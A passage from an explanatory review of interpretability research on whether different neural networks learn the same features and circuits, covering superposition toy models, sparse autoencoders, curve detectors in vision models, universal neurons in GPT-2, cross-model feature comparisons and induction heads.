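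The network had five features of differing importance to store in two hidden values. On dense data, it stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The main condition, sparsity, is plausible for photographs, since most positions in an image contain no car or dog's head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. This may help explain why curves have neurons of their own, since neuron 379 fires at 11% of positions. Polysemantic neurons can also form when there is no shortage of neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites research by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise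 or a sparsity penalty was enough to produce them.

### When features line up with neurons

In the network above, the individual hidden values have no special role. If $O$ is any rotation, then $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$, so a network with weights $OW$ gives the same outputs as one with weights $W$, and the training loss doesn't favor either. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis. Their examples include the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

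A ReLU on the hidden values changes this, because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron stored one feature. When they were active 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons still did, and the other two shared three features. Below about 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. Below about 4%, each feature had its own pair of neurons, which is possible because five neurons make exactly ten pairs.

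These are the best of 1,000 training runs at each sparsity level, so a typical run may be less tidy. Elhage and colleagues also warn that the hidden ReLU doesn't help the network with this task, and that the network avoids it where possible. Still, the experiment shows that one layer can contain both pure and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1's layers do.

A ReLU is therefore not enough to guarantee that neurons from different runs match. If the ten features were independent and equally important, there would be 30,240 equally good ways to assign them to pairs of neurons, ignoring the order of the neurons. Each neuron would respond to four features. With one feature active at a time, two neurons from different runs would have a correlation of 0.58 if they shared three of their four features and 0.17 if they shared two.

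Real features are not independent, and this may lead different networks to combine them in similar ways. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to use opposite directions for features that never occur together and, where there was room, perpendicular directions for features that do. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs might therefore both develop a neuron that responds to cars and dogs. That would be a kind of universality, but it would complicate the matching studies, because two neurons could match very well even if neither detected only one feature.

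Elhage and colleagues also provisionally define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. They give curve detectors as an example and admit that the definition is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem when the definition is used to test universality, because a property that only some large networks detect would not count as a feature.

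### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two networks each store the same three features in two neurons with no ReLU. For equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120° apart. The overlap between any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5, which the ReLU at the output removes. The second network has the same triangle rotated by 45°. These are the neurons' values when one feature is active at full strength:

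| Active feature | Network 1, neuron A | Network 1, neuron B | Network 2, neuron A | Network 2, neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

If the three features are active equally often, every neuron in one network has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with both neurons in the other, so there is no good way to pair them. Every neuron is also polysemantic. But if we measure the activity along the direction of feature 1, we get 1, −0.5 and −0.5 in both networks. The other two features' directions match in the same way, so all three have a correlation of 1 between the networks.

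A 45° rotation is the worst case for two neurons, but in larger layers a rotation can reduce the best correlations much further. In a layer of 256 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a random rotation would typically leave each neuron with a best correlation of only about 0.2. A low matching score is therefore weak evidence against universality wherever a layer may be using superposition. This includes the later layers of AlexNet, where Li and colleagues found few matching neurons. But those layers have ReLUs, which discourage arbitrary rotations, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch superposition explains.

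Measures that allow a rotation, such as the Procrustes score, would rate these two networks as identical. But superposition can make those measures fail too, because two networks can have exactly the same features without any linear map that matches their layers. A third network might store features 1 and 2 in opposite directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and feature 3 at (0, 1). It also recovers any single active feature perfectly. In the triangle, however, the three directions add up to zero, so a linear map that sends features 1 and 2 to opposite points has to send feature 3 to zero. Adding a constant to the map fixes this but gives the wrong answer for images that contain none of the three features.

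Circuits are also harder to compare. Suppose each network passes its two hidden values on to the next layer unchanged, so that each feature should excite only itself. In the triangle networks, the weight from feature 1's direction to feature 2's is −0.5, which looks like inhibition. In the third network it is −1, while the weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is 0. These weights reflect only how each network packed its features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat such weights as a central obstacle to describing a circuit in general instead of explaining one output at a time. The assumption that circuits recur is harder to defend than the assumption that features recur, because networks that do the same thing with the same features can have different weights between them.

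### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy networks we know which directions to look at. In a real network we have to find them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned set:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

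This is nearly the trade-off that Olshausen and Field used on photographs. The main difference is that the autoencoder computes its coefficients $f_i$ in a single step instead of searching for the best ones for each input. The penalty multiplies each coefficient by the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. Another version, called TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.

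An autoencoder trained on the first triangle network could use the three feature directions, with a penalty of 1 for every input. It could also use the two neurons' axes, with separate directions for positive and negative values, but feature 2 would then need coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. The sparsity term therefore favours the true features. An autoencoder trained on the second network would ideally find the same triangle, rotated, and its three coefficients would exactly match those from the first.

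Real autoencoders are less obliging, and two of them trained on the same layer can return different sets of directions.

### New detectors in the gaps

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, the same layers that Olah's team had sorted by hand. Gorton took activity from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and trained the autoencoders on a total of five billion samples. Most positions produce little activity, so those with strong activity were sampled more often.

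The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as neurons. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5 × 5 branch, where the curve detectors are. At eight directions per neuron, the branch's 96 neurons would give 768 directions.

Gorton then tested the directions with the same kind of drawn curves that the original team had used. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded at orientations where the family of neurons has gaps, and filled several of those gaps on a radial tuning curve.

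The autoencoder also decomposed some polysemantic neurons, including neuron 359 in mixed3b, a double curve detector. Its three strongest directions were one detector for each of the two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last direction was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double detector's maximum activation fell and those of the two single detectors rose.

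Neuron 376 in mixed3b, a boundary detector that responds more strongly to fur on one side, turned out to combine a general boundary detector with one specific to fur. Neuron 44 in the second layer, which the original team could not classify, separated into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters.

These results support the claim that features are directions, and they weaken the assumption that neurons are the right unit to compare. The curve neurons in two networks might miss different orientations, even if both networks represent curves at every orientation. But Gorton calls the paper a very early report that presents examples without a systematic defence, and it doesn't count the new curve detectors. It also covers only one network, so it can't show that another network has the same directions.

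In the experiment with neuron 359, whether the layer contains two features or three depends on a setting that the researcher chose. Orientation varies continuously, so an autoencoder with 768 directions available can put a detector at almost any orientation. Filling a gap shows that the layer has information about curves at that orientation, but it doesn't show that the network treats that orientation as a separate item. Gorton did not test whether later layers use the new directions.

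### One curve instead of many detectors

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the curve neurons and Gorton's curve directions are both fragments of a single feature. Nick Cammarata, who did much of the original work on the curve neurons, is a co-author.

As a curve in an image turns through 360°, the layer's response traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues call such a shape a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface inside the space of possible activity. A direction can represent only how much of something is present, while a manifold also has a position along it, which here represents the image curve's orientation.

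To find manifolds, they replaced single directions with blocks of $b$ directions:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ holds their coefficients, which can be negative. $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The penalty depends only on the number of active blocks, not on how many coefficients each active block uses. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and the pattern of coefficients gives its position on the manifold.

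Training penalizes an ordinary autoencoder for every direction it uses, so it tends to divide a loop into segments. Suppose the loop is a circle in a plane. A block with two directions describes every point exactly. With 12 single directions, 30° apart, the autoencoder can use just the nearest one for each point, with an error of at most 26% of the radius. With 24 directions, the maximum error falls to 13%. A larger dictionary therefore contains more "curve detectors", although the circle is the same.

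Fel and colleagues trained a version with 16 directions per block on InceptionV1, and one block stayed active for drawn curves at all orientations. They split its response $m(\theta)$ to a curve of orientation $\theta$ into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + c_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average response, and $a_\omega$ and $c_\omega$ are vectors. The mode $\omega = 1$ repeats after a full turn, $\omega = 2$ after 180° and $\omega = 3$ after 120°. The first three modes account for 89% of the block's variance. Fel and colleagues connect the second mode to a family of neurons whose responses Olah's team had found to repeat after 180°.

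For comparison, the last row below gives the modes calculated for an imaginary family of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves that have a standard deviation of 30°.

| Share of variance | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's response | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Imaginary bell-shaped neurons | 64% | 28% | 7% | 1% |

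Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could explain the higher modes. They gave the same block a pure first mode plus random noise of matching strength, and each higher mode then held only about 0.04% of the variance, which rules out noise as the source. But any family of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves produces higher modes, as the last row shows, regardless of their number or spacing. The modes are therefore a second description of tuning curves that the original team had already measured, and need not be a further discovery about the network.

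All ten curve neurons would fit inside the block's 16 dimensions, so it is not very surprising that one block can cover every orientation. It is more informative that the program put them in the same block, and that three modes, which take up at most six dimensions, hold most of the variance.

Fel and colleagues attribute the large number of curve directions to the autoencoder rather than the network. This explanation is convincing for the autoencoder's directions but less so for the neurons. InceptionV1 has ten curve neurons, each with its own ReLU, and later neurons connect to them individually. These neurons are part of the network rather than a product of the analysis, although their particular orientations may be arbitrary.

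For the universality hypothesis, the manifold removes a problem and creates another. A catalogue of features needs discrete entries, and the earlier comparison between networks with eight and ten curve detectors showed how awkward that is. If the entry is the whole loop, the number of detectors no longer matters. Provided that a network treats all orientations alike, the similarity between its responses to two curves depends only on the angle $\Delta$ between them:

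$$s(\Delta) = \sum_{\omega} p_\omega \cos(\omega\Delta)$$

where $p_\omega$ is the share of variance in mode $\omega$. With the block's figures, curves 36° apart have a similarity of roughly 0.44. Networks with eight and ten detectors could have nearly the same function, and researchers could measure it in any network without matching a single neuron. Fel and colleagues traced the curve manifold only in InceptionV1, so whether the function is universal remains open.

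The new problem is that "feature" no longer has one meaning. Cars and dogs still seem to be separate features, since a network has nothing halfway between them to detect. Curve orientation is continuous, and other properties may be too. In DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the average block used only two to four of its 16 available dimensions. Two blocks tracked brightness and shadows in rendered scenes as the sun moved, regardless of the object shown. Fel and colleagues present the manifold model as a hypothesis, and they expect blocks to fit language and video poorly. Researchers therefore have to determine whether features are discrete for each family separately, since that assumption fails for curves but may well hold for cars.

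### Curves without convolution

All the curve detectors discussed so far come from convolutional networks, so convolution itself might be responsible for them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in a vision transformer, which lets information pass between any two patches of the image.

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three transformers. One transformer was trained on labelled images, one (CLIP) on images with captions, and one (DINOv2) on images alone. The researchers labelled 200 directions per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 people from outside the field found the autoencoders' directions easier to interpret than neurons in every layer.

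The curve detectors are in the second layer of the transformer trained on labels. The researchers plotted radial tuning curves for them, as the original team had done for InceptionV1. Each detector responds to curves at one particular angle, and together they cover all angles.

This is the best evidence so far that curve detectors don't depend on sliding a filter across the image. It strengthens the assumption that the data and the task cause the similarity, but it doesn't isolate them, because a transformer still applies the same weights to every patch and this one had also learned to label photographs. It also supports universality for directions but not for neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a random rotation did not affect neuron matching in transformers.

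Here too, a TopK autoencoder will tend to divide a continuous loop into detectors for particular angles, so the number of detectors and their spacing may come from the autoencoder. The safer conclusion is that both networks represent the orientation of curves through the full 360 degrees. For a closer comparison, researchers could show both networks the same drawn curves and measure how the similarity between each network's responses falls as the angle between curves grows. An untrained transformer would be a useful control, because sparse coding can find oriented stripes in photographs without any network.

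The transformer's design does affect other features. A first-layer detector for L-shaped corners responds only when the corner is well aligned with the grid of patches, and it fails when the corner falls across several of them. A convolutional detector would not depend on such a grid. The early layers also have directions that respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, whatever it shows. The researchers attribute these to the position signals that a transformer receives along with its patches, and note that language models have similar features.

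## Shared neurons and shared features in language models

If universality is a general fact about neural networks, it should also hold for language models. These models read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Most are transformers. As in vision transformers, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a single number in it may not mean anything. Each layer also has a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which reads the residual stream and writes back to it. These neurons have an activation function, which the residual stream lacks, so it makes sense to look for the same neuron in two models. Establishing what a neuron detects is harder than in vision models. A program can draw a curve and rotate it by ten degrees, but words can't be varied in small, measured steps, so researchers rely mostly on correlations over ordinary text.

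### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the neuron-matching experiment of Li and colleagues on text. They used small and medium versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that another group had trained from five seeds per size. They ran 100 million tokens through the models, correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in any layer of the other four models of that size, and kept the most strongly correlated neuron from each.

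As a baseline, they mixed the neurons of each layer by a roughly random rotation, the control that Li and colleagues lacked, and looked for the best partner among the mixtures. A neuron's score is its excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its score is above 0.5, but acknowledge that there is no principled way of choosing this threshold. For example, a neuron with a baseline of 0.3 counts as universal if it has a partner with correlation 0.9 in every model, which gives a score of 0.6, but not if those correlations are 0.7, which gives 0.4.

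In the medium GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family, but it was 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is closer in size to the small GPT-2 than to the medium one, so size can't be the whole explanation.

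The matches that did exist were consistent across models. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most favourable of the four models than in the least favourable. Matched neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Unlike other neurons, universal neurons have large weights and are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, much like the curve neurons in InceptionV1. A typical non-universal neuron's activity before the activation function follows a bell curve, as we would expect if the neuron added up many unrelated things.

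To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as "the token contains a digit", and measured how much of a neuron's variance each test removes:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activity, $y$ is 1 where the test is true, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens for which it is true. Suppose a test is true for 10% of tokens, and a neuron averages 5 on those and 0 on the others, with a variance of 1 within each group. The total variance is 3.25, so the test removes 69% of it.

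Most of the neurons they could classify fall into a few families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. There were universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
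- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to a topic, such as medicine or places in Japan.

Position is one of the few properties of text that varies along a scale, so a plot of a position neuron's activity comes close to a tuning curve. For the other families, the tests can find only categories that somebody thought to look for. The families also contain many near duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so the number of distinct shared features must be well below 1,253.

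Gurnee and colleagues also found a regularity that doesn't depend on matching neurons between models. They used each neuron's output weights to estimate how it changes the score of every possible next token. Some neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, and others lower them. In all five medium models, neurons that raise scores become more common from about halfway through until just before the end, where neurons that lower scores become more common instead. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Models can evidently share an overall organisation even if few of their neurons correspond.

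*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed the training of five GPT-2 models. Universal neurons appeared early, and their number grew steadily, especially in the deeper layers. Over 80% of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, although removing neurons with unusually large weights would be expected to cause some of this damage whether or not other models share them.

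### Why 1% and 83% are not comparable

In AlexNet, Li and colleagues found that 83% of first-layer neurons and 8% of conv4 neurons had a correlation above 0.5 with a neuron in another network. Even 8% is several times the 1.3% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, but the two studies set very different thresholds. Li and colleagues used the raw correlation with one other network, while Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline and averaged over four networks.

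Subtracting the baseline would lower the scores for image classifiers too. The most similar layer of Kapoor and colleagues' ResNet50 still scored 0.739 after rotation, so even a perfectly matched neuron would exceed that baseline by only 0.26. Across the least and most similar layers of their four classifiers, rotation lowered the average score by 0.05 to 0.24. These averages come from a one-to-one matching, and some individual neurons may well exceed their baseline by 0.5, but the typical neuron would fail the test that Gurnee and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

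The evidence therefore doesn't show that vision networks share far more neurons than language models do, but it does weaken the assumption that the neuron is the right unit to compare. Gurnee and colleagues chose the most favourable conditions they could, using models with the same design and training text, and about 99% of the medium model's neurons still weren't universal. They also question whether the neuron is the right unit, but add that the few universal neurons are often easy to interpret.

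### Features from two one-layer models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared directions as well as neurons. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, each with 512 MLP neurons, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's MLP activations. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Each autoencoder replaced the 512 neurons with 4,096 directions, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or base64 (a way of writing binary data as text).

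Bricken and colleagues compared two dictionaries, each a set of directions learned by an autoencoder. They matched each direction in the first with the direction in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly over the same text. The median correlation was 0.72 for directions and 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The best match therefore accounts for about half the variance in a typical direction's activity, but only about a fifth for a typical neuron.

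This is good evidence that directions recur more reliably than neurons, although the comparison isn't quite even. Each direction had 4,096 candidate partners and each neuron only 512, and a larger pool makes a good match by chance more likely. Neither had a rotated baseline. The median of 0.46 for neurons means that a little under half of the neurons in this small model would pass a threshold near 0.5 on the raw correlation, which again shows how much the stricter test used for GPT-2 may have lowered its figure of 1.3%.

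Two features that respond to the same text could still affect the model's output differently. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared the directions' logit weights, the amounts by which a direction raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The logit weights agreed much less than the activities did. The two Arabic directions had an activity correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. In another pair, both directions respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Their activities correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively.

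The low correlation probably comes from the thousands of tokens that neither direction mainly affects. Suppose that two directions each give the full stop a weight of 5, and give 50,000 other tokens independent random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. The full stop's weight is the only one that matters, but it contributes just 0.0005 to a total variance of 0.0105, so the correlation is about 0.05. The small weights look like the interference that superposition produces, and they hardly affect the output because those tokens were already very unlikely.

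Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each direction's activity at a token by its weight for the token that actually came next:

$$A_i(t) = f_i(t)\, v_{i,\,\text{next}(t)}$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the activity of direction $i$ at token $t$, and $v$ is its logit weight. The expression measures how much the direction helped with the prediction. Directions that were active on the same text also had similar scores, so in these models, directions that respond similarly are usually used similarly. This supports the assumption that we can recognise a shared feature from what it responds to, at least where a single layer separates the feature from the output. In a deeper model, many later layers could use the same feature differently.

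Bricken and colleagues call a match between features in two models of the same design, trained from different random seeds, "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". They also report that many of their features resemble ones other researchers had found. Their directions for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals had all appeared as neurons in a language model with a different architecture. Their directions for Canada, Australia and Africa vaguely resemble region neurons in a model trained on images and captions, but they found nothing clearly like that model's emotion neurons. These comparisons rest on descriptions rather than measurements, so two features labelled "Canada" may be only loosely alike. Still, they are some of the few pieces of evidence that connect features across quite different tasks.

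### The arrangement of features in different models

Two models might arrange their features in similar ways even if the individual features differ. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this on models of different sizes and generations in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They mention an earlier finding that the directions for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. This circle resembles the loop that curves trace in InceptionV1. Two models can share such a circle even if the directions for individual months can't be compared directly.

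Lan and colleagues first paired each direction in one model with its most correlated partner in the other. They put the paired directions into two tables, with one row per pair, and compared the tables in two ways. One was SVCCA, which ignores rotation and stretching. The other was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is stricter. It measures the distance between any two directions within each model and checks whether the two sets of distances have the same order. If "king" is closer to "queen" than to "apple" in one model, it should be in the other too.

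They also removed directions that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose members shared no keyword among the five tokens that activated them most. The main results include only one-to-one pairs. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, so the scores describe a subset already selected for agreement.

Their basic control was to shuffle the pairs at random and compute the scores again. These are some of the SVCCA results:

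| Comparison | True pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, one middle layer each | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its fine-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| One-layer model, two autoencoder seeds | 0.94 | 0.004 |

Gemma is a family of models from Google. Its fine-tuned version started from the weights of the original, so it is surprising that the two models of different sizes in the first row scored close to that pair. Middle layers generally had the highest scores. The first layer showed no significant similarity, whereas in vision networks the universality claim is safest for the first layer.

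RSA scores were much lower. The two Gemma 2 models scored 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. The directions are therefore arranged far more similarly than chance would produce, but the distances between them agree only loosely.

A second control used groups of related features. For 24 pairs of emotion features from two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83. Random groups of the same size scored lower, and shuffled pairs scored 0.15. The shuffled score is higher here because a small group is easier to fit by chance. A group of 21 country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, not significantly better than its shuffled score of 0.17.

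An autoencoder might find regularities that come from the text itself, even in a network that had learned nothing. As a third control, Lan and colleagues trained autoencoders on a small Pythia model with randomised weights and compared them with autoencoders trained on the real model. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, which suggests that the similarity comes from what the models learned. But the control is weaker than it looks, because these autoencoders had seen only 100 million tokens, and even on real models, autoencoders trained this briefly kept only 2% to 4% of pairs.

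In the last control, Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same Pythia-70M, changing only the autoencoder's seed. The average score for matching layers was 0.376, well below the score for the two different Gemma models. The one-layer model in the table scored 0.94 on the same kind of test. Each test used only one network, so the whole difference from a perfect score came from the autoencoders.

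These results extend the evidence for universality from vision to text, but they are weak evidence on whether data or model design is responsible. All the models are transformers, and each pair shares a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is better suited to that question because it uses autoencoders to compare transformers with Mamba models, which have a different architecture. Any such comparison still depends on how reliable the autoencoders are.

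### One network, several dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how reliably autoencoders learn the same features. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 directions on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and varying only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the directions learned by two autoencoders.

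Each learned feature has two sets of weights, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both sets pointed to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45°. The best cosine for unrelated directions in this layer would typically be only about 0.15, so the threshold is well above chance but still allows matched features to differ substantially.

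Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 directions trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single dictionary. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared features could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Features that fired more often were more likely to recur in every dictionary, with some exceptions.

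The amount of overlap depends heavily on the autoencoder. It rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty produced more overlap than TopK autoencoders, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with small ReLU dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU type, which may partly explain why their two models matched so well.

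Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of atomic features, meaning features that cannot be split further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of the small GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 directions.

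One way to test whether a dictionary of directions is complete is to add directions from a larger dictionary. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructs the layer's activity more accurately, the added direction carried information it lacked, but if the error rises, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 directions in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such directions to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error.

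Larger dictionaries also contain combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary can list all six, and it describes a blue square with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2. A larger dictionary can give "blue square" its own direction, halfway between blue and square, and describe the same activity with a single coefficient of 1.41. This lowers the penalty to 1.41, so training favours the nine combinations over the six features the network uses.

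Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means that many directions can't be fully reconstructed by adding up the parts found.

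This matters for the assumption that features are discrete items researchers could catalogue. If one laboratory's dictionary lists six colours and shapes and another's lists nine combinations, the catalogues will differ even for two identical networks. The cosine between "blue" and "blue square" is 0.71, just above a matching threshold of 0.7. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their experiments show that these autoencoders don't find such units, but a better method might.

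### Whether the networks differ or the autoencoders do

When a feature appears in one model's dictionary but not in another's, the second network may not have learned it, or its autoencoder may have missed it, split it or merged it with something else. Bricken and colleagues raised both possibilities for their own poorly matched features. Some ambiguity may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs the network's activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

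Paulo and Belrose changed only the autoencoder, so their result provides a ceiling for judging comparisons between two networks, not evidence that networks differ. As a rough model, suppose two networks share a fraction $s$ of their features, and a second autoencoder recovers any given feature with probability $r$. The observed overlap is then $s \times r$. For two autoencoders on one network, $s$ is 1, so the overlap is $r$. If that overlap were 42% and the overlap between two networks were 30%, the networks would share about 71% of their features. If both overlaps were 42%, we would have no evidence that the networks differ.

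The estimate would be too high if shared features are easier to recover, which is plausible because frequent features are the most likely to recur. Both overlaps also have to be calculated with the same measure, the same type of autoencoder and the same amount of training. Paulo and Belrose compared directions by their angles, but angles are meaningless between networks with different axes, so the measure would have to be the correlation of activity over the same text. Lan and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, but their Gemma autoencoders and their two-seed Pythia autoencoders differ too much for the ratio of the two overlaps to be fair.

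Researchers could also avoid the second autoencoder by taking a feature from the first network's dictionary and training a weighted sum of the second network's activity to predict it, much as Li and colleagues predicted one neuron from several. If the prediction holds on new text, the second network has the information and its autoencoder missed the feature. If the prediction fails in every layer, the networks probably differ. A successful prediction wouldn't prove that the second network uses the information, so researchers would next remove that direction from its activity and check whether this worsens the same text predictions as removing the feature from the first network.

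Another option is to train one dictionary on both networks at once. Lan and colleagues mention two such methods, crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders. A joint dictionary avoids mismatches between separately trained dictionaries, but it may overstate universality because the training objective can favour one entry that serves both networks over two separate ones. Applying it to a real network and a randomised one would show how many features it labels as shared when there should be almost none.

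## Shared circuits: induction heads and networks trained on arithmetic

A dictionary of features lists what a network represents but not how the network computes it. The universality claim in *Zoom In* covered both features and circuits. The claim about circuits is stronger, because two networks can share features and still compute them differently.

To find out whether two networks share a circuit, researchers must work out the computation in both. They have traced even the curve circuit in detail in only one image classifier. Some mechanisms in transformers are easier to follow, and tiny networks trained on arithmetic are simple enough for researchers to try to explain completely.

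### How an induction head works

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key computed from each token so far. It then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query best.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If B came after A earlier on and A has just appeared again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Suppose the text so far is "the old mill by the old":

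| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | old | mill | by | the | old |
| Copied from the token before | – | the | old | mill | by | the |

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it, which gives the last row.
2. At position 6, the induction head's query matches keys that contain "old" in the last row. The only match is position 3.
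3. The head copies "mill" from position 3 and raises its score as the next token.

This works for any tokens, including random ones. It normally needs two layers, because in a one-layer transformer the key at position 3 contains no information about the word before "mill".

### Induction heads in models of many sizes

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this period, the 500th token of a passage was at most 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th, which means the models typically gave the correct token at most 1.16 times the probability at the later position. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, or about 1.5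 times the probability.

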